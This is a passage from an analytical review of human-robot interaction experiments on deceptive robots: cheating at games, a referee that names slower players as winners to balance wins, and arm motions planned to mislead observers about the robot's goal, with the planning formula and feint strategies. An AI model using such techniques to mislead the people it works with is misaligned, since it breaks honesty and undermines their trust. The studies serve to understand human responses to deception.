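Litoiu and colleagues took their result as evidence that people have a specialised sensitivity to being cheated, an idea from evolutionary psychology. Leda Cosmides and John Tooby had argued that people who exchange favours need to spot those who take a benefit without doing their part, and that natural selection has therefore equipped the human mind to look for them. Their evidence came largely from reasoning puzzles in which people check whether a rule has been broken. People do much better at these puzzles when breaking the rule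 means cheating someone.

The hypothesis, applied to robots, is that the detector responds to cheating no matter what does it, and that people then quickly come to see the cheater as an agent. A player would recognise the cheat first and attribute intentions to the robot as a result, rather than deciding that the robot has intentions and then accusing it of cheating, as one might expect.

A simpler explanation, which needs no specialised mechanism, is that players pay more attention to a change that makes them lose a round. A player who sees her win disappear has a reason to look closely at what happened and ask why, but she has less reason to question a change that gives her a win. Yasuda and colleagues describe a related possibility, which they call negativity bias. People tend to blame bad outcomes on something outside themselves, and here the robot is the obvious candidate.

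The robot seemed less like an agent when it cheated to turn a loss into a tie than when it cheated to win. It still broke the rules to its own advantage, so a cheating detector ought to have responded. The player also lost a win that she had earned, so she had a reason to pay attention. Under the simple explanation, the weaker effect can be put down to the player losing less, because a tie is only half as bad as a defeat. Under the other explanation, the detector would have to work by degrees, or people would have to see little benefit in a tie gained by cheating. Both accounts are reasonable, but the simple explanation predicts the difference more naturally.

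An experiment could separate the effect of cheating from the effect of losing a win by using a robot that takes a win from the player without cheating. For example, its hand might jam while the player was winning, and a rule announced beforehand would cancel the round. If players saw this robot as an agent as readily as they did the cheating robot, the loss would explain the effect. The robot could also cheat somebody else while the participant watches, so that the participant loses nothing.

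### Cheating, swearing and insults

Yasuda and colleagues looked into a third explanation, that cheating is only one way of breaking a social norm and that any other might have the same effect. In their example, the norm of putting rubbish in bins is enough to explain why someone drops an empty container in a bin, but if the person drops it on the ground, people look for a reason in the person, such as laziness. People might likewise look for a reason in a robot that breaks a norm.

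In this study, 80 people around Yale played 30 rounds against a NAO robot that an experimenter operated from outside the room. The robot played normally except the first two times it lost between rounds 11 and 20, when its response depended on the group. With 20 people, it changed its hand and declared itself the winner. With another 20 it swore about losing, and with 20 more it admitted that they had won but told them they were still bad at the game. With the control group, it said it needed to stretch its hand, then opened and closed it. Unlike Nico's honest version, this control included a hand movement.

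Two people watched the videos and judged from players' expressions whether they reacted emotionally in the round when the robot did something special. Yasuda and colleagues report test statistics for these judgments rather than counts, but with 20 people in each group, only one set of whole numbers fits them. On the first occasion, 18 of the players the robot cheated reacted, as did 18 of those who heard it swear, 19 of those it insulted, and 4 in the control group.

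Unlike ratings given after a game, these reactions come from the moment of the cheat. But almost everyone also reacted to swearing and insults, so a reaction shows only that the player noticed something out of the ordinary. The type of emotion is a little more informative. Players the robot swore at or insulted were amused significantly more often than the cheated players, who more often showed anger, confusion or surprise. Confusion would be expected from a player who has not yet decided whether the robot is cheating or broken.

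Cheating also made people talk more. The two special rounds were about 7% of the game, and players in the control group spoke 6.5% of their words in them, almost exactly what one would expect if the stretching had no effect. Cheated players spoke 35% of their words in those rounds, compared with 10% for players who heard swearing and 15% for players who were insulted. But players varied widely, with a standard deviation of 36 percentage points in the cheating group, and the difference between the cheating and insult groups narrowly missed statistical significance.

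The questionnaire answers bear most directly on whether players attributed intention to the robot. Two coders who didn't know which version each player had met judged whether the player described the robot as an agent, counting answers such as "The robot is cute and full of tricks". The published statistics fit either 15 of the 20 cheated players and 4 of the 20 control players describing it that way, or 16 and 5.

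Either way, the gap is 55 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 26 points. Treating the cheated players' rate as a hit rate and the control group's as a false alarm rate gives a d′ of about 1.5 in both cases, so cheated and control players described the robot quite differently. Both figures measure how people described the robot, though, not how many said it had tricked them. In the control group, 4 or 5 people in 20 wrote about the robot as an agent after only a hand stretch.

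The coders also found significantly more answers that attributed beliefs, intentions or desires to the robot after it cheated than in the control group. One cheated player complained of the robot's "callousness" in rigging the game and its "smug attitude". The robot's face could not change to look smug, so the player presumably read this attitude into it.

Yasuda and colleagues conclude that only cheating leaves a lasting impression of agency. The evidence that cheating does this is stronger than the evidence that swearing and insults don't. The swearing and insult groups fell between the cheating group and the control group, and neither differed significantly from the cheating group. A significant difference from the control in one group but not in another doesn't show that the two groups differ from each other. With 20 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate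 effect of swearing or insults.

The experiment also can't distinguish between the cheating detector and the simpler explanation, because cheating was the only behaviour that made the player lose a round. The robot that swore and the robot that insulted the player both conceded that she had won. If the difference is real, the insult result shows that unpleasantness aimed at the player is not enough to produce the full effect.

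### A cheating robot and a cheating human

Ullman and colleagues asked whether people judge a cheating robot as they would a cheating person. They switched to *Battleship*, a board game in which each player places ships on a grid behind a screen and calls out squares to shoot at on the other's grid. The cheater moved a ship out of the line of fire and then called the shot a miss.

This combines Nico's two cheats, an illegal move and a false report. It is also a real deception, because the opponent can't see behind the screen and has no reason to doubt that he missed. The robot did not deceive the participants, however. They had read a rule that forbade moving ships once the game had begun, and they watched videos filmed from where the ship was visible.

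Ullman and colleagues recruited 200 people online and analysed the answers of 179, excluding the rest for reasons such as technical trouble or not understanding the rules. Of the 179, 87 watched a human player called Kevin and 92 watched a NAO robot with the same name. Everyone saw one video in which Kevin played honestly and one in which he cheated, and half saw the honest game first. After each video they rated Kevin from 1 to 7. The trustworthiness score combines ratings of fairness, honesty and trustworthiness, and the intelligence score combines intelligence and cleverness. The average ratings were as follows.

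| Rating | Honest human | Cheating human | Honest robot | Cheating robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trustworthiness | 5.38 | 1.88 | 5.63 | 2.36 |
| Intelligence | 4.68 | 4.48 | 4.95 | 5.22 |
| Intentionality | 5.02 | 5.81 | 4.91 | 5.29 |

Cheating reduced trust in the human and the robot by similar amounts, 3.5 points for the human and 3.3 for the robot. People rated the robot slightly more trustworthy overall, which might mean that they compared it with what they expected of robots, or hesitated to condemn it after a single game.

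Participants rated the human as slightly less intelligent when he cheated and the robot as slightly more intelligent, and this difference in direction was statistically significant. Ullman and colleagues suggest that people see cheating as clever for a robot but stupid for a human. The robot's intelligence rating was also higher overall, which may be because the researchers told participants that it kept track of its shots from memory, while the human players used a sheet of paper. That can't explain why cheating raised the robot's rating further.

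Cheating raised ratings of intentionality for both players, by 0.79 points for the human but only 0.38 for the robot. The difference between these increases was not significant (p = 0.09), so it is unclear whether people treated the two differently. If they did, they were less sure that the robot had meant to cheat. That would contrast with Kneer's story about the hotel receptionist, in which people attributed an intention to deceive to a robot about as often as to a human when the statement was false.

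This measure is hard to interpret because participants rated the single word "intentionality" without any explanation. Even the honest robot scored almost 5 out of 7, so many people may have taken the word to mean something like playing with a purpose. Ullman and colleagues accept that the item may have confused people. An open question like the one Nico's players answered would have shown whether anyone thought the robot had moved its ship by accident.

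Still, the increase matters for the dispute about the cheating detector. The people watching saw more intention when Kevin moved his ship, even though he was cheating someone else, so cheating can't get attention only because the player loses a round. But this needn't mean that people have a specialised detector. Ullman and colleagues connect the result with the philosopher Joshua Knobe's finding that people are readier to call a side effect of an action intentional if it is harmful. On this view, some of the intention that people see in a cheating robot comes from their disapproval of what it did.

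### Comparing the cheat with the speed-up

Litoiu and colleagues compared a change that helped the robot with one that hurt it, using the same movement for both. Terada and Ito's experiment made no such comparison, so a player who felt outwitted might have been responding to the robot's advantage or only to the surprise.

Variations on the children's game could separate surprise from the impression of a plan. The robot might chant slowly for several rounds and then speed up while the player is standing still, so that it catches nobody. In another version, it might suddenly slow down just when a fast chant would have caught her. If players felt outwitted only when the change of speed helped the robot, they would be responding to what looked like a plan. If they felt outwitted about equally in every version, Terada and Ito's rating would mostly measure surprise, and it would be much weaker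 evidence that people who feel deceived by the robot attribute an intention to it.

Because players in the cheating experiments could also say "it made a mistake", the experiments showed that two cheats with the same result, a round wrongly awarded to the robot, could lead to opposite explanations. Terada and Ito's ratings couldn't have revealed this difference.

The speed-up does have the advantage of breaking no rule, so if it makes people feel tricked, a detector for broken rules can't be the reason. Players also have something to find out before it happens. A player facing Nico can't protect herself even if she expects the cheat, because she has already shown her hand by the time the robot changes its own.

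## A robot referee that names the wrong winner

*A Deceptive Robot Referee in a Multiplayer Gaming Environment* (Vázquez, May and colleagues, 2011) describes a robot that judged which of four players had reacted fastest. It sometimes named a slower player in order to spread the wins more evenly. These false announcements were much harder to check than Nico's at rock-paper-scissors, where players could see both hands.

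The researchers at Carnegie Mellon University hoped that spreading wins more evenly would make people play for longer and with more interest. They also wanted the players to eat healthy food. The winner of each round ate grapes, and the losers ate small pieces of carrot.

### How the robot picked a winner

Vázquez, Carter and colleagues (2017) look back on the game, called ShakeTime!, in *Methods for Studying Group Interactions in HRI*. The robot was a turntable carrying plastic fruits that could vibrate and a vaguely human-looking corkscrew that acted as the referee. Four players sat close together next to it, each with a controller. Under the rules, the first player to press a button when the target fruit vibrated won the round. Esposito and colleagues call the game whack-a-mole, though players pressed buttons rather than hitting anything.

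In its honest mode, the robot named the fastest player. In its two balancing modes, it named whoever had lost the most rounds so far among the players who had pressed within a short window of time. The window was half a second in mode A and one second in mode B.

Suppose four players have finished eight rounds, and in the ninth they press at these times:

| Player | Rounds lost so far | Seconds from vibration to press |
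|---|---|---|
| Ana | 4 | 0.42 |
| Ben | 5 | 0.47 |
| Chloe | 7 | 0.71 |
| Dan | 8 | 1.15 |

An honest referee would name Ana. The researchers' description leaves open whether the robot's window starts with the first press or with the vibration. If it starts with the first press, mode A covers everyone who presses before 0.92 seconds. That includes Ana, Ben and Chloe, and the robot names Chloe because she has lost the most of the three. Mode B stays open until 1.42 seconds and also includes Dan, who wins despite taking nearly three times as long as Ana. If the window starts with the vibration, Ana still loses, because the robot names Ben in mode A and Chloe in mode B.

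### Why the error is hard to catch

Ben pressed only 0.05 seconds after Ana. Tang and McBeath (2019), in *Who hit the ball out?*, tested how well people judge gaps this small. Pairs of students sat on either side of a divider. When a light flashed, each touched a sensor on the back of the other's hand, then said privately who had touched first. When the touches came at the same moment, a student had a 67% chance of saying "I touched first". On average, the touches felt simultaneous only when the student's own came 0.051 seconds after the partner's.

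The bias was about the same size when a mechanical tapper replaced the partner and when students compared their touch with a click. The same researchers found it again in a follow-up, *Egocentric Temporal Order Bias Robust Across Manipulations of Cue Predictability*.

If Ben has this bias, he will feel that he and Ana pressed at about the same moment, so he can easily believe a referee who names him the winner. Ana will feel even further ahead than she was and will be the most likely to object. But when the robot correctly names Ana, Ben may feel cheated because the round seemed to him a tie. Some players will therefore suspect an honest referee, which makes a dishonest one harder to identify.

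ShakeTime! players probably had less information than Tang and McBeath's students, who felt the other person's touch on their own skin. A player watching a plastic fruit would have to notice someone else's finger moving on a controller. Players might therefore miss errors well above 0.05 seconds.

Still, the two windows are ten and twenty times as long as this bias. According to the 2011 paper, the robot balanced the wins imperceptibly. That is believable when it names Ben, but much less so when it names Dan, who pressed 0.73 seconds late. Vázquez and colleagues accept in their 2017 paper that the robot sometimes altered the outcome "noticeably". Only some of its false announcements were near the limit of what people can perceive.

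For larger errors, the deception depended on players trusting the robot more than themselves. The 2011 paper points out that people tend to prefer robots for jobs that need good memory or sharp perception, so a robot seems a natural judge of a close race. A player who thinks she pressed first but hears another name has good reason to doubt her own impression. Unlike Nico, the referee also had nothing to gain by lying.

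Having four players also makes the deception harder to notice. Each false announcement takes a win from one person and gives it to another, while the other two would have lost anyway. Litoiu and colleagues found that a robot's cheating stands out more to players when it goes against them. Here it goes against only one player in four, who is used to losing most rounds.

Someone who kept score might do better. If the window always caught all four players, each would have exactly two wins after eight rounds. With an honest referee and four equally fast players, an even split happens only about 4% of the time, and less often if one player is faster than the rest. A player could find the even split suspicious without having seen a wrong call.

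Some groups started discussing how to figure out the robot's behaviour, which the researchers mention mainly because it distracted people from the game. One player, who didn't want any more carrots, asked the others to let him press first "in the spirit of the team". Neither incident shows that anyone had worked out the balancing rule.

### What the students noticed

Twenty-four university students took part in six groups of four. They experienced both the honest and balancing modes, in an order that varied by group. They rated how honest and reliable the robot was, how suspicious they were of it, and how motivating and appealing they found the game. Before the researchers explained the deception, the students also said whether they thought the robot was malfunctioning.

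According to Esposito and colleagues, many participants struggled to tell whether the robot was in its honest mode or its balancing mode. The review doesn't report what share answered correctly, so readers can't calculate a hit rate or a false alarm rate.

The order of the modes seemed to matter. Suspicion rose among students who went from the honest mode to mode A, but did not change similarly among those who went from balancing to honest play.

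The review is inconsistent about how well supported this result is. It reports no significant effect of mode or order in the first two rounds (apparently stretches of play in one mode) and no interaction effect on suspicion, but then describes an interaction between mode and order. Its discussion section also says that students found it especially hard to tell the modes apart when deception followed honest play, which is the order in which suspicion rose. Students could in principle have become more suspicious without getting better at naming the mode, but the statement in the discussion may be a mistake.

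Students who were more suspicious after the balancing mode also agreed more strongly that the robot was malfunctioning. With 24 independent answers, a correlation has to be at least about 0.40 to be significant at the 5% level, so the link was probably at least moderate in this sample. The true correlation could be much weaker or stronger.

A high suspicion rating therefore doesn't show that a student had detected a lie. She may have suspected a slow sensor or a sticky button, as Nico's players often took its false announcements for mistakes. Or she may have been unsure and agreed with both statements. Vázquez and colleagues say that the link with malfunction held even when the robot altered the result noticeably, so even an obvious error apparently didn't make people rule out a fault.

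A fault like a sticky button always hurts the same player, while the balancing rule takes wins from whoever is ahead and gives them to whoever is behind. To tell the two apart, a player has to follow everyone's results, not just her own, and few people probably do this while watching for a fruit to shake.

Trust fell when a dishonest mode followed the honest one and rose when the honest one came second. Esposito and colleagues present this as an effect of order, but we would also see it if the students trusted the honest referee more, whichever they met first. In that case, they responded to the difference between the modes even though they had trouble naming it. They may have felt that the referee had become less reliable without knowing why.

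### What the order effect implies

One explanation is that people notice deception by comparing it with honest play. Students who began with the honest mode had seen how often each player won. When the balancing started, fast players began to lose rounds they thought they had won, which didn't fit that pattern. Students who began with the balancing mode had no such baseline, so they may have thought the strange results were normal.

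If this is right, people will tend to miss a deception that is there from the start. Terada and Ito's slow robot is an example, since its opponents had never seen it play at full speed before it held back.

But a baseline alone doesn't explain why suspicion didn't change in the other order, since going from a rigged game to an honest one is just as much of a change. Esposito and colleagues suggest that people are sensitive to signs that a robot is becoming more deceptive but not to signs that it is becoming less so. The trust ratings count against this, because they improved when the robot became honest. Perhaps suspicion had little room to fall because students who started with the rigged game had not become very suspicious.

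The pattern could also arise without any special sensitivity to order. Suppose suspicion, on a scale from 1 to 7, starts at 2 when the first game is honest. Suppose also that it rises by half a point in the second session whatever the robot does, because the students have had time to think and have already answered a question about suspicion, and that balancing adds another half point in either session. Students who play the honest game first then go from 2 to 3, while those who start with the rigged game score 2.5 both times. Suspicion rises in one order and stays flat in the other, although balancing has the same effect in both.

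The two accounts differ about the first session. If people need a baseline, students who start with the rigged game should be no more suspicious in that session than students who start with the honest one. On the second account, they should be slightly more suspicious. The review reports no significant difference, but the study was unlikely to detect a small one. With 12 students in each order and ratings that typically vary by 1.5 points from person to person, the margin of error on the difference would be about 1.3 points either way.

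It would have helped if some groups had played two honest sessions, to test whether suspicion rises simply because people are asked about it twice. Other groups could have played two rigged sessions, to test whether people eventually notice a deception that never changes.

The students also played in groups, so they provide less information than 24 people playing separately would. Group members heard the same announcements and could talk to each other, so one person saying the robot was cheating could make three others suspicious. Statisticians often adjust for this by dividing the number of people by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the group size and ρ (rho) measures how alike the answers within a group are. If ρ were 0.3, the 24 students would provide about as much information as 13 independent ones.

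If everyone in a group gave the same answer, there would effectively be only six observations. Suppose three groups started with the honest mode and three with the rigged one. The clearest possible result would be that suspicion rose more in every honest-first group than in any rigged-first group. There are 20 ways to choose which three groups start with the honest mode, so chance alone would produce this result one time in 20.

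Studies of this kind often have few groups, but this number is low even for them. *Robots in Groups and Teams* (Sebo, Stoll and colleagues, 2020), a review of 101 studies, found a median of 12 groups per condition when each condition had different participants. The order effect is a reasonable hypothesis and fits what we know about how people notice change, but this experiment is weak evidence for it.

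### After the students learned the truth

Esposito and colleagues report no significant difference in motivation or appeal between the honest and balancing modes, so the deception didn't clearly achieve its aim. Balancing could still have had a modest effect, because if each of the 24 students is compared across the two modes, an average change smaller than about 0.42 standard deviations would not have reached significance.

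An average could also hide opposite reactions. Players who thought of themselves as slow found the balancing more appealing and motivating, as one would expect, since it helped them. At the debriefing, some students said they liked the strategy, while others said they had lost interest, mostly because they thought it was unfair. It's unclear from the 2011 abstract whether those who objected were the faster players.

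The researchers asked the students whether they would play again after each mode and once more after the debriefing. Learning that the robot had lied didn't make them less willing. Vázquez and colleagues take this as evidence that deception need not put people off interacting with robots, though a drop among a few fast players would be hard to detect in a sample of this size. The students may also have said yes because it committed them to nothing and the people asking had built the robot.

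The students were more accepting of lying by this robot than by robots in general. This could mean that people forgive a robot they have met, or that they don't much mind being lied to about grapes and carrots. Vázquez and colleagues lean towards the second explanation. They expect people to tolerate more lying from entertainment robots, and doubt that people would accept it as readily in other circumstances. The comparison can't show which explanation is right, because each student had to imagine "robots in general", and someone picturing a hospital robot would have good reason to be stricter.

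## A robot arm that moves as if toward the wrong object

Players of ShakeTime! could finish a whole game without learning which of the referee's announcements were false. But when a robot arm reaches as if for one bottle and then takes another, the end of the movement shows which bottle it was aiming for. A person watching may still miss the feint as it happens, and may afterwards think the arm moved that way because of how it bends.

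Dragan, Holladay and Srinivasa (2015), in *Deceptive robot motion*, studied such movements in seven experiments. They call a movement deceptive if it makes the observer believe that the robot is heading somewhere other than its real goal. Dragan and Srinivasa (2014), in *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning*, had already planned robot movements around what an observer would infer, to help people who work alongside robots. The deceptive arm uses the same knowledge of observers to mislead them.

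### How an observer guesses the goal

Suppose a robot's hand starts in front of two bottles, one on the left and one on the right, and drifts to the left. Most people would guess it is reaching for the left bottle, because going left would be a detour on the way to the right one. Dragan and colleagues base their model on this reasoning. The observer expects the robot to move efficiently, so she considers a goal more probable the less effort the robot would have wasted so far if it were heading there.

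The expectation seems realistic for simple scenes. When the researchers asked six people to draw the normal path of a robot shown as a disc on a screen, all six drew a straight line from start to goal.

In symbols, the probability that the observer gives to a goal G is

P(G | path so far) = (1/Z) × exp(−C − V_G(Q)) / exp(−V_G(S))

S is the starting point, Q is where the hand is now, and C is the cost of the path so far. V_G(Q) and V_G(S) are the lowest possible costs of reaching the goal from Q and from S. The function exp raises e, about 2.718, to the power in brackets, and Z scales the results so that the probabilities of all the goals add up to 1. The researchers calculate cost by adding up the squared speed over the whole movement, so a straight path at a steady speed has the lowest cost.

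Apart from the scaling, the formula equals exp(−W), where W = C + V_G(Q) − V_G(S). W is the wasted effort, meaning the total effort of the trip if the robot goes on to G from here, minus the least effort the trip could have taken.

Suppose reaching either bottle directly from the start takes 5 units of effort. The robot's goal is the right bottle, but it has used 3 units moving to the left. From there, reaching the left bottle would take another 2.5 units and reaching the right bottle another 4. The whole trip would take 5.5 units for the left bottle and 7 for the right, which is 0.5 and 2 units more than the direct routes. The scores are exp(−0.5) = 0.607 for the left bottle and exp(−2) = 0.135 for the right. Dividing each score by their sum gives the left bottle a probability of 82% and the right bottle, the true goal, 18%.

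The 3 units the robot has already used count equally against both bottles, so they cancel out. The model's guess therefore depends on where the hand is now, not on the route it took. A person who had watched the hand hover over one bottle for a while would probably take that into account.

A good deceptive path keeps the probability of the true goal low for as long as possible. The researchers' program adds up this probability over the whole movement and looks for the path with the smallest total. It starts from the straight path and gradually bends it to lower the total while avoiding obstacles.

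### Three ways to mislead

To learn how people would do this, Dragan and colleagues asked six volunteers and a professional animator to draw deceptive paths for the on-screen robot in eleven scenes. In the nine main scenes, 67% of the volunteers' paths were exaggerating, meaning that the robot veers conspicuously towards a decoy, an object it doesn't want, and turns to its real goal late. Another 14% were switching, which lean towards each object in turn, and about 5% were ambiguous, which stay midway between the objects for as long as possible. In 7%, the robot went straight to the decoy before it changed course. The few remaining paths included attempts to make the robot look broken, which would mislead an observer about its condition as well as its goal.

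Theories of human deception distinguish showing something false from hiding something true. Exaggerating shows a false goal, which theorists call decoying. Switching hides the true goal by confusing the observer, which they call dazzling. Dragan and colleagues classify the ambiguous path as masking, and Esposito and colleagues put Terada and Ito's slow robot in the same category.

The model can produce all three. To exaggerate, the program maximises the probability of the decoy. To switch, it maximises the probability of whichever object the robot is meant to suggest at that moment. To make the path ambiguous, it keeps the two probabilities as close as it can.

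The two bottles in the example have the same cost from the start, so their probabilities depend only on the difference between their remaining costs. A bottle gets a probability of 27% if its remaining cost is one unit higher than the other's, and 12% if it is two units higher. The table shows the probability of the true goal at three moments, using invented costs for each path.

| Path | A quarter of the way | Halfway | Three quarters of the way | Average |
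|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight to the true goal | 62% | 73% | 88% | 74% |
| Switching | 27% | 73% | 27% | 42% |
| Ambiguous | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Exaggerating | 27% | 12% | 18% | 19% |

Every path eventually reveals the true goal, because the hand has to arrive there. Until then, the exaggerating path deceives best because it makes the observer confident in the wrong goal, while the ambiguous path only leaves her unsure.

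In *From Legible to Inscrutable Trajectories*, Yammanuru, Lusardi and colleagues (2026) apply this model to robots that have to be clear to friendly observers and misleading to hostile ones. They give more weight to the early part of a movement, which is reasonable if an opponent who guesses the goal late has little time to act on it.

### Which movement misled people most

To test these predictions, Dragan and colleagues showed each online participant one video of a robot movement that stopped partway. Participants guessed which object the robot was going for and rated their confidence from 1 to 7. The researchers scored each path by how often people guessed wrong. They also used the confidence ratings, adding them to a path's score when the guess was wrong and subtracting them when it was right.

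They compared the three strategies in an experiment with 360 recruits, 313 of whom passed a control question. The exaggerating path misled people most, followed by the ambiguous path and then the switching path. All the differences were statistically significant.

The ambiguous path misled people more than the model predicted. The robot moved straight between two objects, and the model's observer would have given each a 50% chance of being the goal. Many viewers were unsure, but a surprisingly large number were very confident that the robot was "clearly" going for one of the objects. So a robot may not need to show people a false goal to make them believe in one, because some will choose a goal by themselves.

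Chen, Savas and colleagues (2022), in *Deceptive Planning for Resource Allocation*, found the same ranking in a different task. Their 317 participants watched a team of simulated agents cross a grid and guessed which two of three places the team was heading for. Exaggerated paths lowered their scores more than ambiguous ones did, especially early in the journey.

Chen and colleagues also found that people did better when the true goals were closer to the start. They mirrored the map to rule out a preference for one side of the screen, and the pattern remained. The model of Dragan and colleagues doesn't include a preference for nearby goals, because it measures wasted movement against the most efficient path to each goal, however long that path is. If people do favour nearby goals, a nearby object should make a better decoy than the model implies.

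In another experiment, with 234 people, the program's exaggerating path did almost as well as the one the animator drew. One volunteer's path, in which the robot circled the decoy as if hovering over it, did better than both towards the end, and people kept believing in the decoy for longer. By the last clip, 65% of those who saw the program's path had identified the true goal. Hovering would not improve a path under the model, since it adds to the hand's past movement but hardly changes its current position.

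The study of 120 people tested only exaggeration, using a real arm with seven joints. Half the participants saw the arm reach deceptively for one of two bottles, and the other half saw it reach directly. The published test statistic implies that wrong guesses were roughly 70 to 75 percentage points more common with the deceptive reach.

These guesses measure whether viewers noticed the deception in time, but the viewers' comments suggest that a correct guess is weaker evidence of noticing than a wrong guess is of failing to notice. A few people picked the right bottle from the very beginning because they had mistaken ideas about how the arm could swing round, so they avoided being deceived without noticing the deception.

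Other viewers did notice that the movement was odd but thought it had a mechanical cause. One thought the arm had jerked to one side just to get into position for moving to the other. As with Nico's false announcements, people found an innocent explanation, this time because they didn't know how a jointed arm has to move.

### Whether players took the feint as deliberate

The viewers in these experiments had nothing at stake, and nobody asked them what they thought of the robot. Dragan and colleagues therefore had 12 people from the local community play against the arm in person. Each player had to work out which of two bottles the robot would grab and steal it first. Players scored higher the faster they did this.

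The game began with two practice rounds in which the arm reached straight for one bottle and then the other, so every player saw that it could. In the third round, the arm feinted. The researchers had moved the bottles slightly by then to leave players some doubt about how the robot could move, which made it easier to blame the feint on the arm's mechanics.

After the feint, the researchers asked players whether the robot's movement had at first made it seem to be going for the other bottle. They then asked those who said yes whether this was intentional and whether the robot was reasoning about what the player would think. Because the first question describes the deception, the answers show how players explained it but not whether they would have brought it up themselves.

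Seven of the 12 thought the robot had deceived them on purpose, and five thought it had not. Three of those five thought the movement was mechanically necessary, including one who said the arm had to stretch out. The other two thought a programmer had created the movement by hand, so the robot hadn't worked it out itself.

Those two people did not clearly miss the deception, since they may have thought the programmer meant to mislead them. If so, nine of the 12 saw a purpose behind the feint, although only seven thought the purpose was the robot's own.

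Players also rated the robot from 1 to 7 on four qualities, before and after the feint. For each quality, the table shows the size of the average change divided by the standard deviation of the players' individual changes, calculated from the published test results.

| Rating | Direction | Size of change | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good at being an adversary | Up | 1.33 | below 0.001 |
| Trustworthy | Down | 0.99 | below 0.01 |
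| Engaging | Up | 0.71 | 0.032 |
| Intelligent | Up | 0.50 | 0.11 |

Testing four ratings makes it more likely that at least one will look significant by chance. The Bonferroni correction, a common remedy, divides the usual 5% threshold by the number of tests, which makes it 1.25% here. Only the changes in the adversary and trust ratings meet that threshold. Dragan and colleagues say so in their analysis, but in their closing discussion they list engagement and intelligence among the ratings that deception significantly increases. The increase in intelligence ratings was not significant even before the correction, since it averaged 0.75 points with a margin of error of nearly a point.

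The experiment also had no control group whose third round was honest, so some of the change might have come from the round itself, in which the game became real and the player might lose. Players who thought the feint was accidental also rated the robot as a significantly better adversary, perhaps because the movement worked against them either way. Trust seems less likely to drop just because the game has started, but the experiment can't rule that out.

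Several players who trusted the robot less said that it had kept to the rules, but that they now knew it could trick them. One man who thought the feint was intentional trusted the robot as much as before because it had broken no rules. Both views fit feints in sport, which people don't consider cheating but which teach an opponent to be careful.

Seven of the 12 participants called the feint intentional. With so few people, the share in the wider population could plausibly be anywhere from about 28% to 85%, so it is unclear whether most people would agree with them. The researchers found larger changes in the ratings of these seven than in those of the other five, but the groups are small and the researchers call the finding very preliminary.

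A larger experiment makes two of the rating changes more believable. In *The Turkish Ice Cream Robot*, Kim, El-Helou and colleagues (2025) built an arm that imitates the street vendors who hold out an ice cream and pull it away as the customer reaches for it. Ninety people took a cone from the arm twice, once directly and once after a series of tricks, in random order. Nobody told them beforehand that the robot might trick them. After the tricks, they rated the robot as more engaging but less reliable, ethical and transparent.

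The rise in engagement was about 0.8 standard deviations of the individual changes, close to the 0.7 that Dragan and colleagues found with 12 people. Rated reliability fell about as much as trust did in the bottle game. People also rated the ice cream robot as slightly more competent, which is at least in the same direction as the doubtful result for intelligence. But these tricks went on for some time and were obvious, so they don't show whether people take a single brief feint as deliberate. Kim and colleagues asked how deceptive the robot was, but not whether it meant to be.

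### Six rounds in a row

The robot feinted once in the bottle game. In their last experiment, Dragan and colleagues studied what happens when a robot repeatedly tries to deceive the same person. They expected exaggeration to fail, because with only two objects, a player who knows the robot always suggests the wrong one can choose the other.

The researchers recruited 60 people online and analysed the answers of 51. Everyone watched the on-screen robot in six scenes. In each scene, the movement stopped halfway, participants guessed the goal, and then they saw the rest, so they always found out whether the robot had misled them. One group always saw the exaggerating path, and another always saw the ambiguous path. The last group saw a mixture, in which the robot sometimes exaggerated towards the decoy and sometimes made its true goal especially clear.

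The researchers derived the mixture from a small game. The player either trusts the robot's movement and picks the object it suggests, or picks the other one. She wins a point if she is right and loses one if she is wrong, and the robot's score changes by the opposite amount.

| | Robot shows its true goal | Robot feints |
|---|---|---|
| Player trusts | Player +1, robot −1 | Player −1, robot +1 |
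| Player distrusts | Player −1, robot +1 | Player +1, robot −1 |

Suppose the robot feints with probability q. A player who trusts it averages (1 − q) − q = 1 − 2q points a round, and one who distrusts it averages 2q − 1. The distrustful player therefore gains 0.6 points a round on average if the robot feints 80% of the time, as does the trusting player if it feints 20% of the time. Both players average zero points only when q = ½. The calculation makes precise, for this one game, Terada and Ito's remark that deception depends on the proportion of honest moves to treacherous ones.

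The robot in the mixed group always feinted in the first round, when players didn't expect it, and then followed the half-and-half rule.

In the first round, the exaggerating path fooled everyone who saw it, in both groups, while the ambiguous path fooled only about 40%. By the sixth round, the exaggerating path had become much less effective, and the ambiguous path misled significantly more people. Over all six rounds, the ambiguous path produced wrong guesses about half the time and the exaggerating path somewhat less often, but the difference wasn't significant. The mixture misled people significantly more than either path alone.

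Players in the mixed group kept trusting the robot. They tended to guess wrong in rounds 1, 2, 4 and 6, when it feinted, and did better in rounds 3 and 5, when it showed its true goal. This sequence favoured the mixed strategy. A player who always trusted the robot would be wrong in four of the six rounds, or 67%, compared with an average of 58% if the first round were always a feint and a fair coin decided the other five. Part of the mixed strategy's advantage over the ambiguous path therefore came from the sequence that happened to come up, and Dragan and colleagues expect the two strategies to become indistinguishable over a long series.

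With about 17 people in each group, the experiment gives only a rough estimate of how fast players learn. The participants were also guessing at a disc on a screen, and a player who had just lost a real bottle to a robot arm might learn faster.

### Why the feint wears out

The exaggerated feint depends on the observer's belief that robots take efficient paths to their goals. She has good reason to believe this until she sees the robot turn away from the decoy, a movement that wins it the round but also gives her evidence against the belief. Each further feint adds to that evidence. If the robot always feints, she eventually learns that a path towards the left bottle means it wants the right one, and its goal becomes as easy to predict as if it never feinted.

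A simple calculation shows why this takes a few rounds and why a mixture slows it down. Suppose a player starts as if she had already seen the robot make three honest movements and one feint. Her trust in the next movement is the share of honest ones so far, which is 3 out of 4, and she updates the count after each round.

| Round | Trust if the robot always feints | Trust if it feints in rounds 1, 2, 4 and 6 |
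|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 60% | 60% |
| 3 | 50% | 50% |
| 4 | 43% | 57% |
| 5 | 38% | 50% |
| 6 | 33% | 56% |

From the fourth round on, a player whose opponent always feints does better by betting against it. The player facing the mixture never reaches that point, because the two honest rounds restore her trust. The starting numbers are invented, and a more suspicious player would change her mind sooner, but the pattern resembles the one Dragan and colleagues found.

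Terada and Ito's slow robot can hide its speed only until its first fast chant, because chanting slowly afterward won't make people forget how fast it can go. A robot arm's feint reveals only what the arm did on one occasion, so another feint can work after a few honest movements.

When Dragan and colleagues asked people to feint with their own arms, one participant said that exaggerating the movement in a game would make an opponent suspicious. This person preferred to reach for the decoy normally, which is less striking and would presumably take an opponent longer to recognise as a trick.

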